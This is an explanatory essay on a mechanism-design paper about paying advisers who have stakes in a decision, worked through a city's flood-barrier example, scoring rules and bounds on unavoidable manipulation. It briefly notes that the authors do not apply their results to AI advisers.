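# Paying strategic advisers for accuracy on a limited budget: can it stop them manipulating decisions, including AI-assisted ones?

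## Paid advisers with a stake in the decision

Belief elicitation, a branch of economics and computer science, studies how to get people to state honestly how likely they think an event is. Its standard tool is a payment that depends on the probability a person states and on whether the event happens. If the payment formula is well chosen, the person expects to earn most by stating the probability they actually believe. This works for people who care only about the payment, but many advisers have other interests. For example, a consultant on flood risk may own part of a firm that builds flood defences, and an alarming forecast may earn her more through the firm than an accurate one earns her in fees.

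Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, turn this situation into a model. Somebody has to take a decision, asks several advisers for a probability, acts on the answers and pays for accuracy out of a limited budget, while some of the advisers gain or lose by the decision. The authors ask how far the decision will drift from the one that honest answers would have produced, and how much of the drift a well-designed payment can remove. (Not all of it, when the advisers have interests of their own; bribes from an outsider turn out to be easier to deal with.)

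### The city and its twenty experts

The authors' main example is a city government that has to decide how much to invest in flood barriers. It will spend at least 30 million dollars and at most 130 million, depending on how likely a severe flood is within the next five years. It asks 20 experts for that probability and wants to apply this formula, in millions of dollars:

f = 30 + 100 × (mean flood probability)

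A mean of 0.4 gives 70 million. The city has set aside another 5 million to pay the experts. Some have ties to building firms and want large barriers. Others want small barriers because they own land near the site that would lose value.

The city is the *principal*, the person or body that asks for advice, pays for it and takes the decision. Each expert is an *adviser* ("recommender" in the paper). An adviser's *belief*, q, is the probability she actually holds, and her *report*, r, is the probability she gives the city. The city would like to apply its formula to beliefs but sees only reports, so we need to distinguish two formulas. The *target decision function* states what the city would do if it knew the true beliefs. The *decision rule* turns the reports it receives into a sum of money. The obvious choice is to use the same formula for both, but the paper also allows them to differ.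 A city might do better with a decision rule that, for instance, gives less weight to extreme reports, if the reduction in exaggeration outweighs the loss of honest information.

*Manipulation* is the difference between the decision the city makes and the one it would have made if the experts had reported their true beliefs. Suppose the experts' beliefs average 0.40 and their reports average 0.46. The city spends 76 million instead of 70 million, so the manipulation is 6 million. The definition relies on what the experts believe, even if they are wrong about floods, so twenty sincere but badly mistaken experts produce no manipulation.

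An adviser's *stake* is what she gains or loses per unit of the decision, apart from what the city pays her. Suppose a building firm makes five cents of profit on each dollar the city spends, and an adviser owns 2% of the firm. Her stake is a tenth of a cent per dollar, or 1,000 dollars per million. A landowner whose plot loses 2,000 dollars in value for each million spent has a stake of the opposite sign and twice the size. The stake is a constant rate, so the last million spent is worth as much to the firm as the first. This simplification fits the firm better than it fits a landowner who loses his view as soon as any barrier goes up.

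The *budget* is the most the city may pay all the advisers combined, regardless of their reports and the weather. Payments cannot be negative, so the city cannot fine an adviser who turns out to be wrong.

The moves come in this order:

1. The city announces its decision rule and its *payment rule*, the formula that fixes each adviser's pay from the reports and the outcome.
2. Each adviser studies her own data. She also knows her own stake, and the city does not.
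3. She forms a belief and sends in a report.
4. The city puts the reports into the decision rule and commits the money.
5. Time passes, and everybody sees whether the flood came.
6. The city pays the advisers.

An adviser's payoff is her payment plus her stake multiplied by the amount the city spent. In step 3, she chooses the report that maximizes her expected payoff.

Step 5 works only if the city and the experts can agree on whether the event happened, and if the barriers do not affect whether it happens. An extreme storm meets the second condition, since no barrier prevents a storm. Flood damage in the city would not meet it, because a large barrier would make a correct warning look wrong by preventing the damage.

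### Why an adviser without a stake tells the truth

Accuracy payments are easy to get wrong. Suppose each expert reports a probability r of a flood, and the city pays her 100,000 × r dollars if the flood comes and 100,000 × (1 − r) dollars if it does not. An expert who believes the chance is 0.6 expects 0.6 × 60,000 + 0.4 × 40,000 = 52,000 dollars if she reports 0.6, but 60,000 dollars if she reports 1, so she claims to be certain. The expected payment is a straight line in r, so it is highest at one end of the range. Experts therefore report 1 if their belief is above one half and 0 if it is below.

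A *proper scoring rule* is a payment rule under which an adviser with no other interest expects to earn most by reporting truthfully. It is *strictly* proper if every other report earns her less. The trick is to bend the line so that its peak sits at the adviser's belief, wherever that happens to be. For the flood example, the city can do this by paying each adviser

(β/3n) × (o·r − r²/2 + 1)

where β is the budget, n is the number of advisers, and o is 1 if the flood comes and 0 if it does not. With a budget of 5 million and 20 advisers, the factor in front is one twelfth of a million, or about 83,300 dollars.

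To see that this rule is strictly proper, take an adviser with belief q and no stake. When she reports she does not know o, but she expects it to equal 1 with probability q, so its average value to her is q. Her expected payment is therefore

(β/3n) × (q·r − r²/2 + 1)

and its derivative with respect to her report is

(β/3n) × (q − r).

The derivative is positive when r is below q and negative when r is above q, so the adviser earns more by moving her report toward q. It is zero only at r = q, where she earns the most. The proof doesn't require the city to know q.

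Suppose an expert believes the probability of the flood is 0.9 and reports 0.9. If the flood comes, the bracket is 0.9 − 0.405 + 1 = 1.495, and she receives about $124,600. If it does not come, the bracket is 0.595, and she receives about $49,600. Her expected payment is about $117,080. If she reported certainty instead, she would receive $125,000 with the flood and about $41,670 without it, for an expected payment of about $116,670. Exaggerating would therefore cost her a little over $400 on average.

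This is small compared with a fee of more than 100,000 dollars. Reporting r instead of q lowers the expected payment by (β/6n) × (r − q)², so the loss grows with the square of the misreport. A misreport of 0.1 costs 417 dollars, and a misreport of 0.01 costs about four. Even four dollars gives an adviser with no stake a reason to tell the truth, but a stake in the decision can outweigh so small a loss.

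The remaining parts of the formula do not affect the incentive to be honest. Without the "+1", an expert who reported 0.9 and then saw no flood would owe the city 33,750 dollars. The constant keeps her pay positive without changing the derivative. The more familiar quadratic score, −(r − o)²/2, gives the same incentives because it differs from o·r − r²/2 only by o²/2, which does not contain r. The highest possible payment is 125,000 dollars, for reporting that a flood is certain when one then happens, and twenty such payments total 2.5 million, half the budget. The 3 in the denominator comes from a general formula that has to stay within budget for much less regular decision functions than this one.

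The proof requires the adviser to value every dollar equally, so that a second 50,000 dollars is worth as much to her as the first. Many people are more cautious than that. Under this payment rule, the gap between an adviser's two possible payments is about 83,300 dollars times her report, r. At r = 0 the gap is zero, and she collects 83,300 dollars whatever the weather. A cautious expert would therefore lower her report to make her income safer, even if she had no stake in the barriers. Wüthrich and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming that advisers care only about expected totals.

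### What the city does not know

In the model, the city does not know what the experts believe. It also does not know what data each expert has, how she interprets the data, how large her stake is, or even how likely different stakes are.

Wüthrich and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ask experts for everything they privately know, although a well-known result in mechanism design, the revelation principle, suggests that a designer loses nothing by doing so and making it in each participant's interest to be honest. Each expert would have to report her data, her view of what data the others might have, how she thinks all of it bears on the flood, and her interests. A hydrologist can't set out her judgement that completely, so the city asks for one number and has to rely on that.

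The same ignorance rules out some powerful tools from auction theory. Crémer and McLean (1988) and Mezzetti (2004) studied cases where one participant's information affects what another's is worth, and where the designer knows the underlying probabilities and can use them to check one person's statement against another's. The city doesn't know these probabilities. It needs a payment rule that performs acceptably whatever the experts know or own, so the model's guarantees are about the worst case. A real city usually knows more than this (a register of interests would at least show who has shares in a building firm), but a scheme designed for complete ignorance makes no use of that knowledge.

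In the model, the advisers know more than the city does. They all know how likely each kind of data, outlook and stake is among their colleagues, but not which colleague has which. An adviser's beliefs are also assumed to be independent of her stake, so learning that an expert owns part of a building firm would tell you nothing about how likely she thinks a flood is. This is doubtful in practice, since people who expect floods are presumably more inclined to go into the barrier business. If such an expert sincerely puts the chance of a flood at 0.7 and her colleagues put it at 0.4, the payment rule rewards her for saying 0.7, and her report doesn't count as manipulation under the model's definition.

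### Guessing what the other advisers will do

Under the city's formula, an expert can choose her report without considering the other nineteen experts. Raising it by 0.1 adds half a million dollars to the spending whatever they report, and her payment depends only on her own report and the weather. Other decision rules can make her colleagues' reports matter to her choice. Suppose the city spent the full 130 million dollars if the mean report reached 0.5, and only 30 million otherwise. If the other nineteen average 0.8, the mean passes 0.5 even when she reports zero, so her report changes nothing. If they average exactly 0.5, her report decides whether the city spends the extra 100 million dollars. What she should report therefore depends on what she expects the others to report, and the same is true for each of them.

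Game theorists usually handle this with an equilibrium. They assume each adviser has a plan that states what she would report for every combination of data, outlook and stake she might have. The plans form a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium* if no adviser could raise her expected total by changing her own plan while the others kept theirs. "Bayes" is in the name because each adviser has to average over the others' private information to work out her expected total.

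Equilibrium is a demanding assumption because each adviser must guess the others' plans correctly, and twenty experts whom the city hires for a single question have had no chance to learn each other's habits. A weaker requirement is that reports be *rationalizable*. A report is rationalizable if it is the best choice given some guess about what the other advisers will do. The guess may be wrong, but it must treat the others as also choosing what is best given guesses of their own, and those guesses must meet the same condition. Wüthrich and colleagues choose this concept because it covers everything a rational adviser might do.

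For their formal results, they apply the reasoning only twice. An adviser responds as well as she can to what she expects the others to do, and she expects each of them to do the same, given some belief about the rest. Further rounds could only rule out more reports, so the reports that survive two rounds include all the rationalizable ones, which in turn include all the equilibrium ones.

The choice of concept makes both kinds of result stronger. The results showing that a payment rule keeps manipulation small hold for everything on the long list, including the reports of advisers who misjudge one another. Where manipulation is unavoidable, the result holds for equilibria, so confusion among the advisers can't explain the manipulation.

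### Where the model comes from

Scoring rules began in weather forecasting. In 1950 Glenn Brier published a method in the *Monthly Weather Review* for verifying probability forecasts, and the quadratic rule above derives from it. Later work extended the idea from one forecaster to many, through wagering schemes and prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. Most of this literature covers how to elicit a forecast but does not model what anybody will do with it.

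Research on decision markets and decision scoring rules, notably by Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder in 2011 and by York, Dahleh and Parkes in 2021, introduced a decision that depends on the forecasts. It addressed a different problem, which is that the decision may determine whether anyone sees the outcome. If forecasts persuade a car maker not to build a new electric model, nobody will learn how it would have sold, so the forecasts of its sales can't be scored. The forecasters in these papers still had no outside interest in the decision.

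Wüthrich and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first paper on information elicitation to formalise the case where advisers have a stake in the decision. This is true only on a narrow reading, because earlier theorists had already studied traders with outside reasons to push a prediction market's price, and forecasters whose stake in a decision is known to the principal, who can offset it. The paper is new in combining several advisers, stakes that the principal does not know, a fixed budget, and a measure of how much manipulation is unavoidable.

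The authors first posted the paper in 2023 under another title and have changed it a good deal since. The rewritten manuscript, Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2024), already has the present title, the flood example and the payment rule they recommend. They have since revised it again, and the result on unavoidable manipulation, Theorem 2 in the 2024 manuscript, is now Theorem 1. Anyone following a citation by theorem number will need to check which version it refers to.

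All the advisers in the authors' examples are human: climate scientists in the flood case and, in a simulated lending case, people who judge whether a borrower will repay. The algebra does not require a human adviser, but it does assume that the adviser weighs the payment against the stake and picks the report with the highest expected total. The authors do not examine whether an AI system that supplies a probability behaves this way, so applying their results to AI-assisted decisions extends the model and needs separate evidence.

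## Why any stake distorts the decision

When an adviser with a stake in the decision distorts her report, she moves the decision in her favour but loses some expected accuracy pay. Her gain is proportional to the size of the misreport, while her loss, as we have seen, is proportional to its square. Halving the misreport therefore halves the gain but cuts the loss to a quarter, so if the misreport is small enough, she always gains more than she loses.

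### The flood example worked through

Take the expert who owns 2% of a building firm, which gives her a stake, c, of 0.001. If she reports x more than she believes, spending rises by 100x/n million dollars. In millions of dollars, she gains

c × (100/n) × x

through her shares and loses

(β/6n) × x²

in expected pay. With 20 experts and a budget of 5 million, this gives:

| Misreport | Gain through shares | Loss of expected pay | Net |
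| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | $50 | $4 | +$46 |
| 0.02 | $100 | $17 | +$83 |
| 0.06 | $300 | $150 | +$150 |
| 0.10 | $500 | $417 | +$83 |
| 0.12 | $600 | $600 | 0 |
| 0.20 | $1,000 | $1,667 | −$667 |

Her best misreport is the one at which a little more exaggeration would cost exactly as much as it earned. Setting the derivative of gain minus loss to zero gives 100c/n = (β/3n) × x, and therefore

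x = 3c × 100/β = 0.06.

If she believes 0.40, she reports 0.46. The city spends 300,000 dollars more than it should, and she ends up 150 dollars better off.

The number of experts does not appear in the formula, because it divides her influence and her pay equally. If all twenty experts had her stake, each would add 0.06 to their report and the city would overspend by 6 million dollars. A landowner with a stake of −0.002 would subtract 0.12 from their report and cut spending by 600,000 dollars. Stakes in opposite directions offset each other because the city averages the reports. If she and the landowner were the only experts with stakes, the city would underspend by 300,000 dollars.

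A larger budget or a smaller stake shrinks the misreport but never removes it. If the budget for accuracy payments were ten times larger, at 50 million dollars, she would still add 0.006 and move 30,000 dollars of spending. If she owned 0.02% of the firm instead of 2%, she would add 0.0006, move 3,000 dollars of spending and make a profit of one and a half cents. An adviser in the model would shade a forecast even for that amount, though few real people would.

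Under this rule, an expert with a stake stays honest only if they have no way to exaggerate. An expert who is already certain of a flood can't report a higher probability, and one who believes the probability is 0.97 can overstate it by at most 0.03.

### Could another payment rule make small lies expensive?

Replacing the quadratic rule with another strictly proper scoring rule doesn't deter small lies if the expected payment is still a smooth curve with its peak at the truth. Such a curve is flat at its peak, so a very small lie barely reduces the expected payment. Wüthrich and colleagues describe a small zone around the adviser's true belief in which the stake gives a stronger incentive than the score.

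The budget limits how far a designer can solve this with a payment that changes abruptly at certain reports, so that an adviser would lose a lot of money by crossing one of those points. To see why, suppose the city has only one adviser and can spend the whole 5 million on her. Let *gap(r)* be her payment for report r if the flood comes minus her payment if it doesn't. Her expected payment is then the no-flood payment plus her belief times *gap(r)*.

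Now take two probabilities, a and b, with b the larger. An adviser who believes a loses something by reporting b, and an adviser who believes b loses something by reporting a. When we add the two losses, the no-flood payments cancel and leave

(b − a) × (gap(b) − gap(a)).

This holds for every proper scoring rule, including those with abrupt changes. Each payment is between zero and 5 million, so the gap is between −5 million and +5 million, and it can rise by at most 10 million as the report goes from 0 to 1.

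If we divide that range into 200 steps of 0.005, the losses over all the steps add up to at most 0.005 × 10 million = 50,000 dollars, an average of at most 250 dollars per step. Each step up also raises spending by 500,000 dollars, which is worth 500 dollars to an adviser with a stake of 0.001. However the city spreads the losses, at least one step has a loss of 250 dollars or less, so the adviser comes out at least 250 dollars ahead on that step. If her belief lies at the bottom of it, she will misreport. A misreport never raises her expected accuracy pay, so the gain of at least 250 dollars must come from her stake, which means she must move spending by at least 250,000 dollars.

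Therefore, if the city applies its formula directly to the report of a sole adviser with this stake, every payment rule within the budget allows at least 250,000 dollars of manipulation for some belief she might hold.

### Spreading the budget over several advisers

With several advisers, the designer can also make an adviser's pay and her influence on the decision depend on what her colleagues report. The city could try to ensure that only a few advisers influence the decision at any given set of reports, and then spend the whole budget on those few. Wüthrich and colleagues allow for such schemes, so their proof has to show that these fail too.

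The argument uses a random walk through the advisers' reports. The walk starts from any set of reports and replaces those of k advisers, one at a time in random order, with new reports chosen beforehand. Each new report is at most δ away from the one it replaces.

To deter each change, the city needs to have money on the adviser who is about to move. Suppose there are 20 advisers in the walk and none has moved yet. Each is equally likely to go first, and their payments total at most β, so the expected payment to the first mover is at most β/20. After one move there are 19 left, and the expected payment to the next mover is at most β/19. This continues up to the last mover, who could be getting the entire budget. The total over the walk is at most

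β × (1/20 + 1/19 + … + 1/2 + 1).

The sum in brackets is a *harmonic sum*, which is about 3.6 for 20 advisers. If the city could always have its whole budget on the right person, the total would be 20β, so the random order puts most of the money on the wrong people. The same limit applies to what the movers receive just after they move, when anyone who has already moved could have been the latest to do so.

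Small payments give weak incentives because the cost of a misreport depends on how much the gap changes, and small payments limit that change. The total cost of all the misreports along the walk is therefore limited too. If the decision moves a long way over the same walk, at least one step must move it a lot at little cost. Dividing that step into smaller ones, as with the single adviser, then produces a misreport that benefits the adviser more than it costs.

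### Sensitivity and Theorem 1

*Sensitivity* measures how strongly the target decision function, f, responds to advisers' beliefs. Wüthrich and colleagues define it through the same walk. As the reports change one by one, add up how far f moves at each change, counting rises and falls alike. Let Λ(k, δ) be the largest expected total that any such walk can produce with k advisers who each move by at most δ. Then

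sensitivity = the maximum over k and δ of Λ(k, δ)² / (δ × k × log(3k)).

The logarithm is a convenient substitute for the harmonic sum, which is always slightly smaller. Dividing by δ makes a function count as more sensitive if a small misreport is enough to shift it, because small misreports cost the adviser less. An ordinary derivative would capture the same idea for a smooth function, but the sensitivity measure is also meant to cover functions with jumps, which have no derivative at the jump.

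For the city's formula, a change of δ in one report moves spending by 5δ million, so k such changes move it by 5kδ million. The ratio is then 25kδ/log(3k), which is largest when all 20 experts change their reports by the full range from 0 to 1. This gives a sensitivity of 500/4.09, or about 122.

Theorem 1 covers every mechanism, meaning every combination of a decision rule with a strictly proper payment rule that stays within the budget β. Let γ be the total stake, an upper limit on the sum of the advisers' stakes with each counted as positive. For any such mechanism there are stakes within that limit, and beliefs, for which every Bayes-Nash equilibrium has

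manipulation ≥ (1/16) × (γ/β) × sensitivity,

apart from a correction that becomes negligible as the stakes get small. Sensitivity is zero only if f ignores the advisers' beliefs altogether, so a city that wants to use its experts' knowledge can't rule out manipulation with any finite budget.

The bound is numerically weak. With a total stake of 0.001 and a budget of 5 million, it is (1/16) × 0.0002 × 122 million, or about 1,500 dollars. The payment rule in the flood example allows up to 300,000 dollars of manipulation for the same total stake, about 200 times as much. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a much better rule exists for this city, and it is of little use for estimating a loss in dollars.

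It also shows that manipulation grows in proportion to the total stake, shrinks in proportion to the budget, and grows with the square of how steeply the decision responds to reports. In the flood example, suppose the city's formula had a slope of 200 instead of 100. The expert would exaggerate twice as much, because each point of exaggeration would earn her twice as much. Each point would also move spending twice as far, so the manipulation would be four times as large. Wüthrich and colleagues prove an upper limit that follows the same pattern for formulas like the city's, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of the proof.

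### Why yes-or-no decisions are the worst

Suppose the city thinks a mean probability below 0.4 is no cause for alarm and one above 0.6 is decisive. It spends 30 million in the first case and 130 million in the second, with spending rising linearly in between. The total swing is still 100 million, but between 0.4 and 0.6 each expert's report now has five times as much influence.

The authors have a simpler lower limit on sensitivity that suits this case. If m advisers each move f by at least L per unit of their report, as long as all their reports stay within σ of some central point, then

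sensitivity ≥ m × σ × L² / log(3m).

For the original formula, with L = 5 and σ = 0.5, the limit is about 61. (The exact figure was 122; the simpler limit is lower because it counts only moves outward from the middle of the range.) For the narrow band, with L = 25 and σ = 0.1, the limit is about 305, five times as large, because the same swing is squeezed into a fifth of the range.

If the city narrows the band further, the limit keeps rising, and a yes-or-no threshold is where this ends. An adviser whose belief is just below the threshold can then produce the whole swing with an arbitrarily small misreport. To see what this does to the bound, we need the full version of Theorem 1, without the simplification for small stakes:

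manipulation ≥ (1/16) × Λ² / (k × δ × (β/γ) × log(3k) + k × Λ).

Suppose f jumps by d at some point and one adviser steps over the jump, so that k = 1 and Λ is at least d. As the step δ shrinks to zero, the term containing the budget disappears and the bound becomes d/16. This bound is the same for any budget and any stake above zero. If crossing a threshold changes spending by $100 million, the unavoidable worst-case manipulation is at least $6.25 million.

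A city that applies the threshold directly to the reports can do much worse, because its worst case is the full 100 million. The factor of 1/16 allows for cleverer decision rules, such as one that replaces the jump at the threshold with a gradual ramp.

Thresholds of this kind are common. The paper gives the example of a bridge that a city will build only if the probability of staying under budget is at least 0.8. Suppose a city has a single flood expert, pays her by the quadratic rule from a budget of 5 million dollars, and builds a barrier of fixed size only if she reports a probability of at least 0.8. If she believes 0.79, reporting 0.8 costs her 83 dollars in expected pay. If she believes 0.799, it costs her 83 cents. An abrupt change in the payment at 0.8 can raise these amounts, but the budget still limits them. By the formula for the two losses, a misreport of 0.00001 can't cost her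 more than 100 dollars under any payment rule within the 5 million dollar budget.

### How much the worst case tells us

The bound for thresholds is alarming partly because it describes the worst belief an adviser could hold. If the barrier is worth 100 dollars to the expert, under the quadratic rule she reports honestly unless her belief is between about 0.789 and 0.8. If her belief were equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, she would change about one decision in ninety. With 10,000 dollars at stake, the range would start at about 0.69 and she would change about one decision in nine. So a tiny stake can reverse a yes-or-no decision, but it rarely will. Under the city's original formula, by contrast, a small stake distorts the spending at almost every belief, though never by much.

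In the theorem, the city commits to a mechanism first, and Wüthrich and colleagues then pick the stakes and beliefs that do that mechanism the most harm. In the case they construct, one adviser holds the entire stake and the advisers all know one another's beliefs. The theorem doesn't establish how often such cases occur. It also counts stakes by size alone, even when they cancel. If ten experts have a stake of 0.001 and ten have a stake of −0.001, the total stake is 0.02, as large as if all twenty wanted higher barriers. Under the city's formula, each of them misreports by 0.06, unless her belief is too close to 0 or 1, but the opposing errors cancel and the spending comes out right.

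The assumption that seems most open to challenge is that an adviser who lies loses nothing except accuracy pay. The whole argument depends on her losing almost nothing by telling small lies, and the model leaves out any dislike of lying. Suppose the expert with shares in the building firm would give up 200 dollars to avoid telling any lie, however small. Her best misreport would earn her only 150 dollars, so she tells the truth. A dislike that grows with the size of the lie could also keep her honest. Each percentage point of exaggeration earns her 50 dollars through the shares, so she would tell the truth if avoiding each point were worth more than 50 dollars to her.

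An adviser's reputation for accuracy helps less than one might expect. If clients judge her by comparing her forecasts with what happened, her reputation is another score that depends on her report and the outcome. If that score is highest on average when she is honest, a small exaggeration lowers it very little. Otherwise, the score gives her another reason to misreport.

### Why changing the decision rule is no escape

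So far the city has mostly applied its target formula directly to the reports. It could use a different decision rule, F, that makes manipulation less attractive or corrects for it afterwards.

Suppose the city suspects that one of its experts has a stake of 0.001, and decides to subtract 0.06 from whatever she reports. If the suspicion is right, she adds 0.06, the city subtracts it, and the spending matches her true belief. But if she has sold her shares, she reports honestly and the city spends 300,000 dollars too little. The correction depends on knowing the stake, and in this model the city doesn't know it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), which studies paying experts who care about the decision, also concludes that in general the principal cannot ensure truthful reporting.

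The city could instead respond less strongly to every expert's report. For example, it could spend 55 + 50 × (mean report) million dollars, which agrees with the original formula at a mean of 0.5 but has half the slope. The expert then adds only 0.03 and moves spending by 75,000 dollars instead of 300,000. But the city also responds half as strongly to honest reports. If all twenty experts honestly report 0.4, it spends 75 million dollars where its original formula called for 70 million. That 5 million dollar error is far larger than the 225,000 dollar reduction in manipulation.

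This could still be worthwhile in some circumstances. If all twenty experts had stakes of 0.001 in the same direction, halving the slope would cut the manipulation from 6 million to 1.5 million, and little information would be lost for beliefs close to 0.5. But the city would need some reason to think it was in that situation.

The proof of Theorem 1 generalizes this trade-off. If F stays within ε of f everywhere, where ε is the theorem's lower bound, then F responds to reports almost as strongly as f does, and an adviser with a stake can manipulate it almost as easily. If F differs from f by more than ε at some set of beliefs, then advisers who hold those beliefs and have no stake will report them honestly, but the city will still miss its target by more than ε. Wüthrich and colleagues count this miss as manipulation too, although nobody has misreported and the error comes from the city's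 own rule.

Deciding by lottery doesn't help either. The city could make the probability of building a barrier rise smoothly with the reports, which would remove the jump from a yes-or-no decision. But the advisers care only about expected totals, so a 60% chance of a barrier affects them exactly as 60% of a barrier would, and the same bound applies.

The theorem covers only strictly proper payment rules. A city confident that most of its experts wanted large barriers could instead use an improper rule that rewarded low reports, hoping the two biases would cancel. But experts without a stake would then have a reason to understate the risk, and the city would again be relying on a guess about interests it cannot see.

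## How to spend a limited budget on accuracy payments

The city can't rule out manipulation, but it can try to get as much honesty as possible for its 5 million dollars. Under the quadratic rule, a misreport of a given size reduces an expert's expected payment by the same amount, whatever she believes. This wastes money when misreports affect the decision much more at some probabilities than at others. If the city builds nothing below a probability of 0.4, an expert who reports 0.15 instead of 0.10 doesn't change the decision, so the city gains nothing by deterring her.

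Wüthrich and colleagues therefore propose the *adaptive-payment rule*, a proper scoring rule that puts the strongest accuracy incentives where reports move the decision most.

### The rule as a set of small bets

A proper scoring rule works like a set of small bets. For every probability x between 0 and 1, the city offers the expert a bet that wins her 1 − x if the flood comes and loses her x if it doesn't. An expert with belief q expects to gain q − x from this bet, so she wants every bet with x below q and no others. If she reports r, the city gives her every bet with x below r, so she gets exactly the bets she wants by reporting q.

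Under the quadratic rule all the bets are the same size. The adaptive-payment rule makes them larger where the decision is steeper. Let s(x) be the steepest slope the decision can have with respect to her report when that report is x, whatever the other advisers say. Let S be the integral of s(x) over all reports from 0 to 1. The size of the bet at x is

δ(x) = s(x) + S.

(This δ is a weighting function and has nothing to do with the step size in Theorem 1.) If m advisers have some influence on the decision, each of them receives

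(β/3m) × ( ∫₀ʳ δ(x)(o − x) dx / ∫₀¹ δ(x) dx + 1 ).

To check that the rule is proper, replace o by its expected value q and differentiate with respect to r. The slope of the expected payment is

(β/3m) × (δ(r) / ∫₀¹ δ(x) dx) × (q − r).

Since δ is always positive, this is positive below q, negative above q and zero only at q. The term S keeps δ positive. Without it, the bets would shrink to zero wherever the decision is flat, and an expert whose belief lies there would have no reason to report it accurately. The integral of δ is 2S, so half of the total bet size is spread evenly over all possible reports and the other half follows the slope of the decision.

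The rule also stays within budget. After the division, an adviser can win or lose at most 1 on the bets, so the large bracket lies between 0 and 2 and her payment is at most 2β/3m. All m advisers together cost at most two thirds of the budget. The rest covers small quadratic payments to advisers whose reports the target decision function ignores. A real city would not hire these advisers, but the model requires every adviser to have a strict reason to be honest.

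In the flood example, each expert's report moves spending by 5 million dollars per unit at every x. Both s(x) and S are therefore 5, and δ is 10 everywhere and cancels from the formula. The remaining integral is o·r − r²/2, which is the quadratic rule used in that example. The rule doesn't need to be adapted to a decision that responds equally to all reports.

### A steep decision, worked through

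Suppose the city has a single expert and a steeper formula. It spends nothing if she reports less than 0.45 and 100 million dollars if she reports more than 0.55, and spending rises in a straight line in between. The slope on this ramp is 1,000 million per unit, so s is 1,000 there and 0 elsewhere, and S is 100. The bets then have size 1,100 on the ramp and 100 elsewhere, and their integral is 200. Compared with a quadratic rule that has the same factor β/3, the incentive to be accurate is 5.5 times as strong on the ramp and half as strong elsewhere.

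Suppose the expert owns 0.2% of the building firm, which gives her a stake of 0.0001, and believes the probability is 0.47. Honest advice would lead the city to spend 20 million dollars. With a budget of 5 million, her best report under each rule is:

| | Quadratic rule | Adaptive-payment rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report | 0.530 | 0.481 |
| City spends | $80 million | $30.9 million |
| Manipulation | $60 million | $10.9 million |
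| Her gain through shares | $6,000 | $1,091 |
| Her loss of expected pay | $3,000 | $545 |

The improvement depends on how steep the ramp is. For a ramp of width w, the adaptive-payment rule reduces manipulation by a factor of (1 + w)/(2w), as long as the reports stay on the ramp. The factor is 1 if the ramp covers the whole range from 0 to 1, 1.5 if it covers half that range, and 25.5 if its width is 0.02.

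With a larger stake, the expert may exaggerate enough to get the maximum spending. If she owns 2% of the firm and her belief is 0.45, she reports 0.55 under either rule, and the city spends 100 million dollars when it should have spent nothing. The adaptive-payment rule still helps because she lies over a narrower range of beliefs, from about 0.37 to 0.55 instead of about 0.20 to 0.55 under the quadratic rule.

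The advantage can disappear when there are several advisers. Suppose the city has 20 experts and applies the same ramp to their mean report. Whatever one expert reports, she can affect the spending for some average of the other nineteen reports. If she reports 0.1, for example, she can affect it when the others average a little over 0.5. Since s(x) is the steepest slope over all the reports her colleagues might make, it is the same at every x, and the adaptive-payment rule reduces to the quadratic rule. To concentrate the incentive, the city would need to know roughly what the others will report, and in the model it has no such information.

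### What the rule guarantees

An adviser who exaggerates from q to r accepts a series of bad bets to move the decision. She stops at the point where the next bet would cost her more than it gains her. The bet at r costs her

(β/3m) × (δ(r)/2S) × (r − q)

per unit of report, and it gains her at most her stake times s(r). Since s(r) is smaller than δ(r), her misreport can't be larger than

6 × m × S × |c| / β.

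The slope at r cancels out. Where the decision responds more to her report, she is more tempted to lie, but the bets are also larger, so the limit on her misreport is the same however steep the decision is.

To turn this into a limit on manipulation, multiply it by the steepest slope the decision has anywhere, L, and add up over the advisers. This gives Theorem 2:

manipulation ≤ 6 × (γ/β) × (m × S × L).

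Wüthrich and colleagues call the last bracket *differentiable sensitivity*, using the largest S of any adviser. It is a more conservative measure than the sensitivity in Theorem 1, since it combines the largest value of each quantity even if those values come from different advisers or reports. Differentiable sensitivity is infinite if the decision has a jump, so this theorem gives no guarantee for yes-or-no thresholds. But the limit on the misreport doesn't depend on what the adviser expects her colleagues to do, so the theorem covers all rationalizable reports.

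For the city's original formula with 20 experts, the differentiable sensitivity is 20 × 5 × 5 = 500. A total stake of 0.001 and a budget of 5 million then give a limit of 600,000 dollars. The actual manipulation was 300,000 dollars. The limit is twice as large because the proof allows for s being as large as δ, and here s is half of δ.

### How close this is to the best possible

Theorem 3 compares this upper limit with the lower one from Theorem 1 for a class of *bounded-linear* functions. These take the mean of the reports, multiply it by a slope ℓ, and keep the result within some range. They may also cap how far a single report counts, so that it can't pull the mean further than it would at a distance α from a chosen central value. The city's formula belongs to this class, and so does the single expert's ramp. For all of these functions, the worst-case manipulation under the adaptive-payment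 rule is at most

12 × (γ/β) × (α × ℓ² / m),

and under any mechanism whatsoever it is at least

(1 / (640 × log(3m))) × (γ/β) × (α × ℓ² / m),

again leaving out a correction that is negligible for small stakes. Apart from the logarithm, the two limits change in the same way with the stake, the budget, the slope, the cap and the number of advisers. Wüthrich and colleagues describe the rule as optimal up to logarithmic factors.

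This is a statement about how manipulation scales, and the two limits are far apart in dollars. With 20 advisers, the upper limit is about 31,000 times the lower one. For the city's formula, the limits are $600,000 and $19, although applying Theorem 1 directly to the formula raises the lower one to about $1,500. A rule that allowed a hundredth as much manipulation as the adaptive-payment rule would be consistent with both theorems.

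We know more about the case of a single adviser. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Eliciting Information from participants with Competing Incentives and Dependent Beliefs*, the first version of the paper, did not yet have the adaptive-payment rule and claimed that the quadratic rule was optimal in the worst case. They considered the loss of expected pay from a misreport of size ε, at whichever belief makes that loss smallest. No rule that pays one adviser between 0 and β can make this minimum loss larger than

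β × ε² / (1 − ε).

Under a quadratic rule whose payments range from 0 to the full budget β, a misreport of size ε costs the adviser β × ε² in expected payment, whatever the adviser believes. With a budget of 5 million dollars, a misreport of 0.1 costs the adviser 50,000 dollars under this rule, and no rule can guarantee a cost above about 55,600 dollars.

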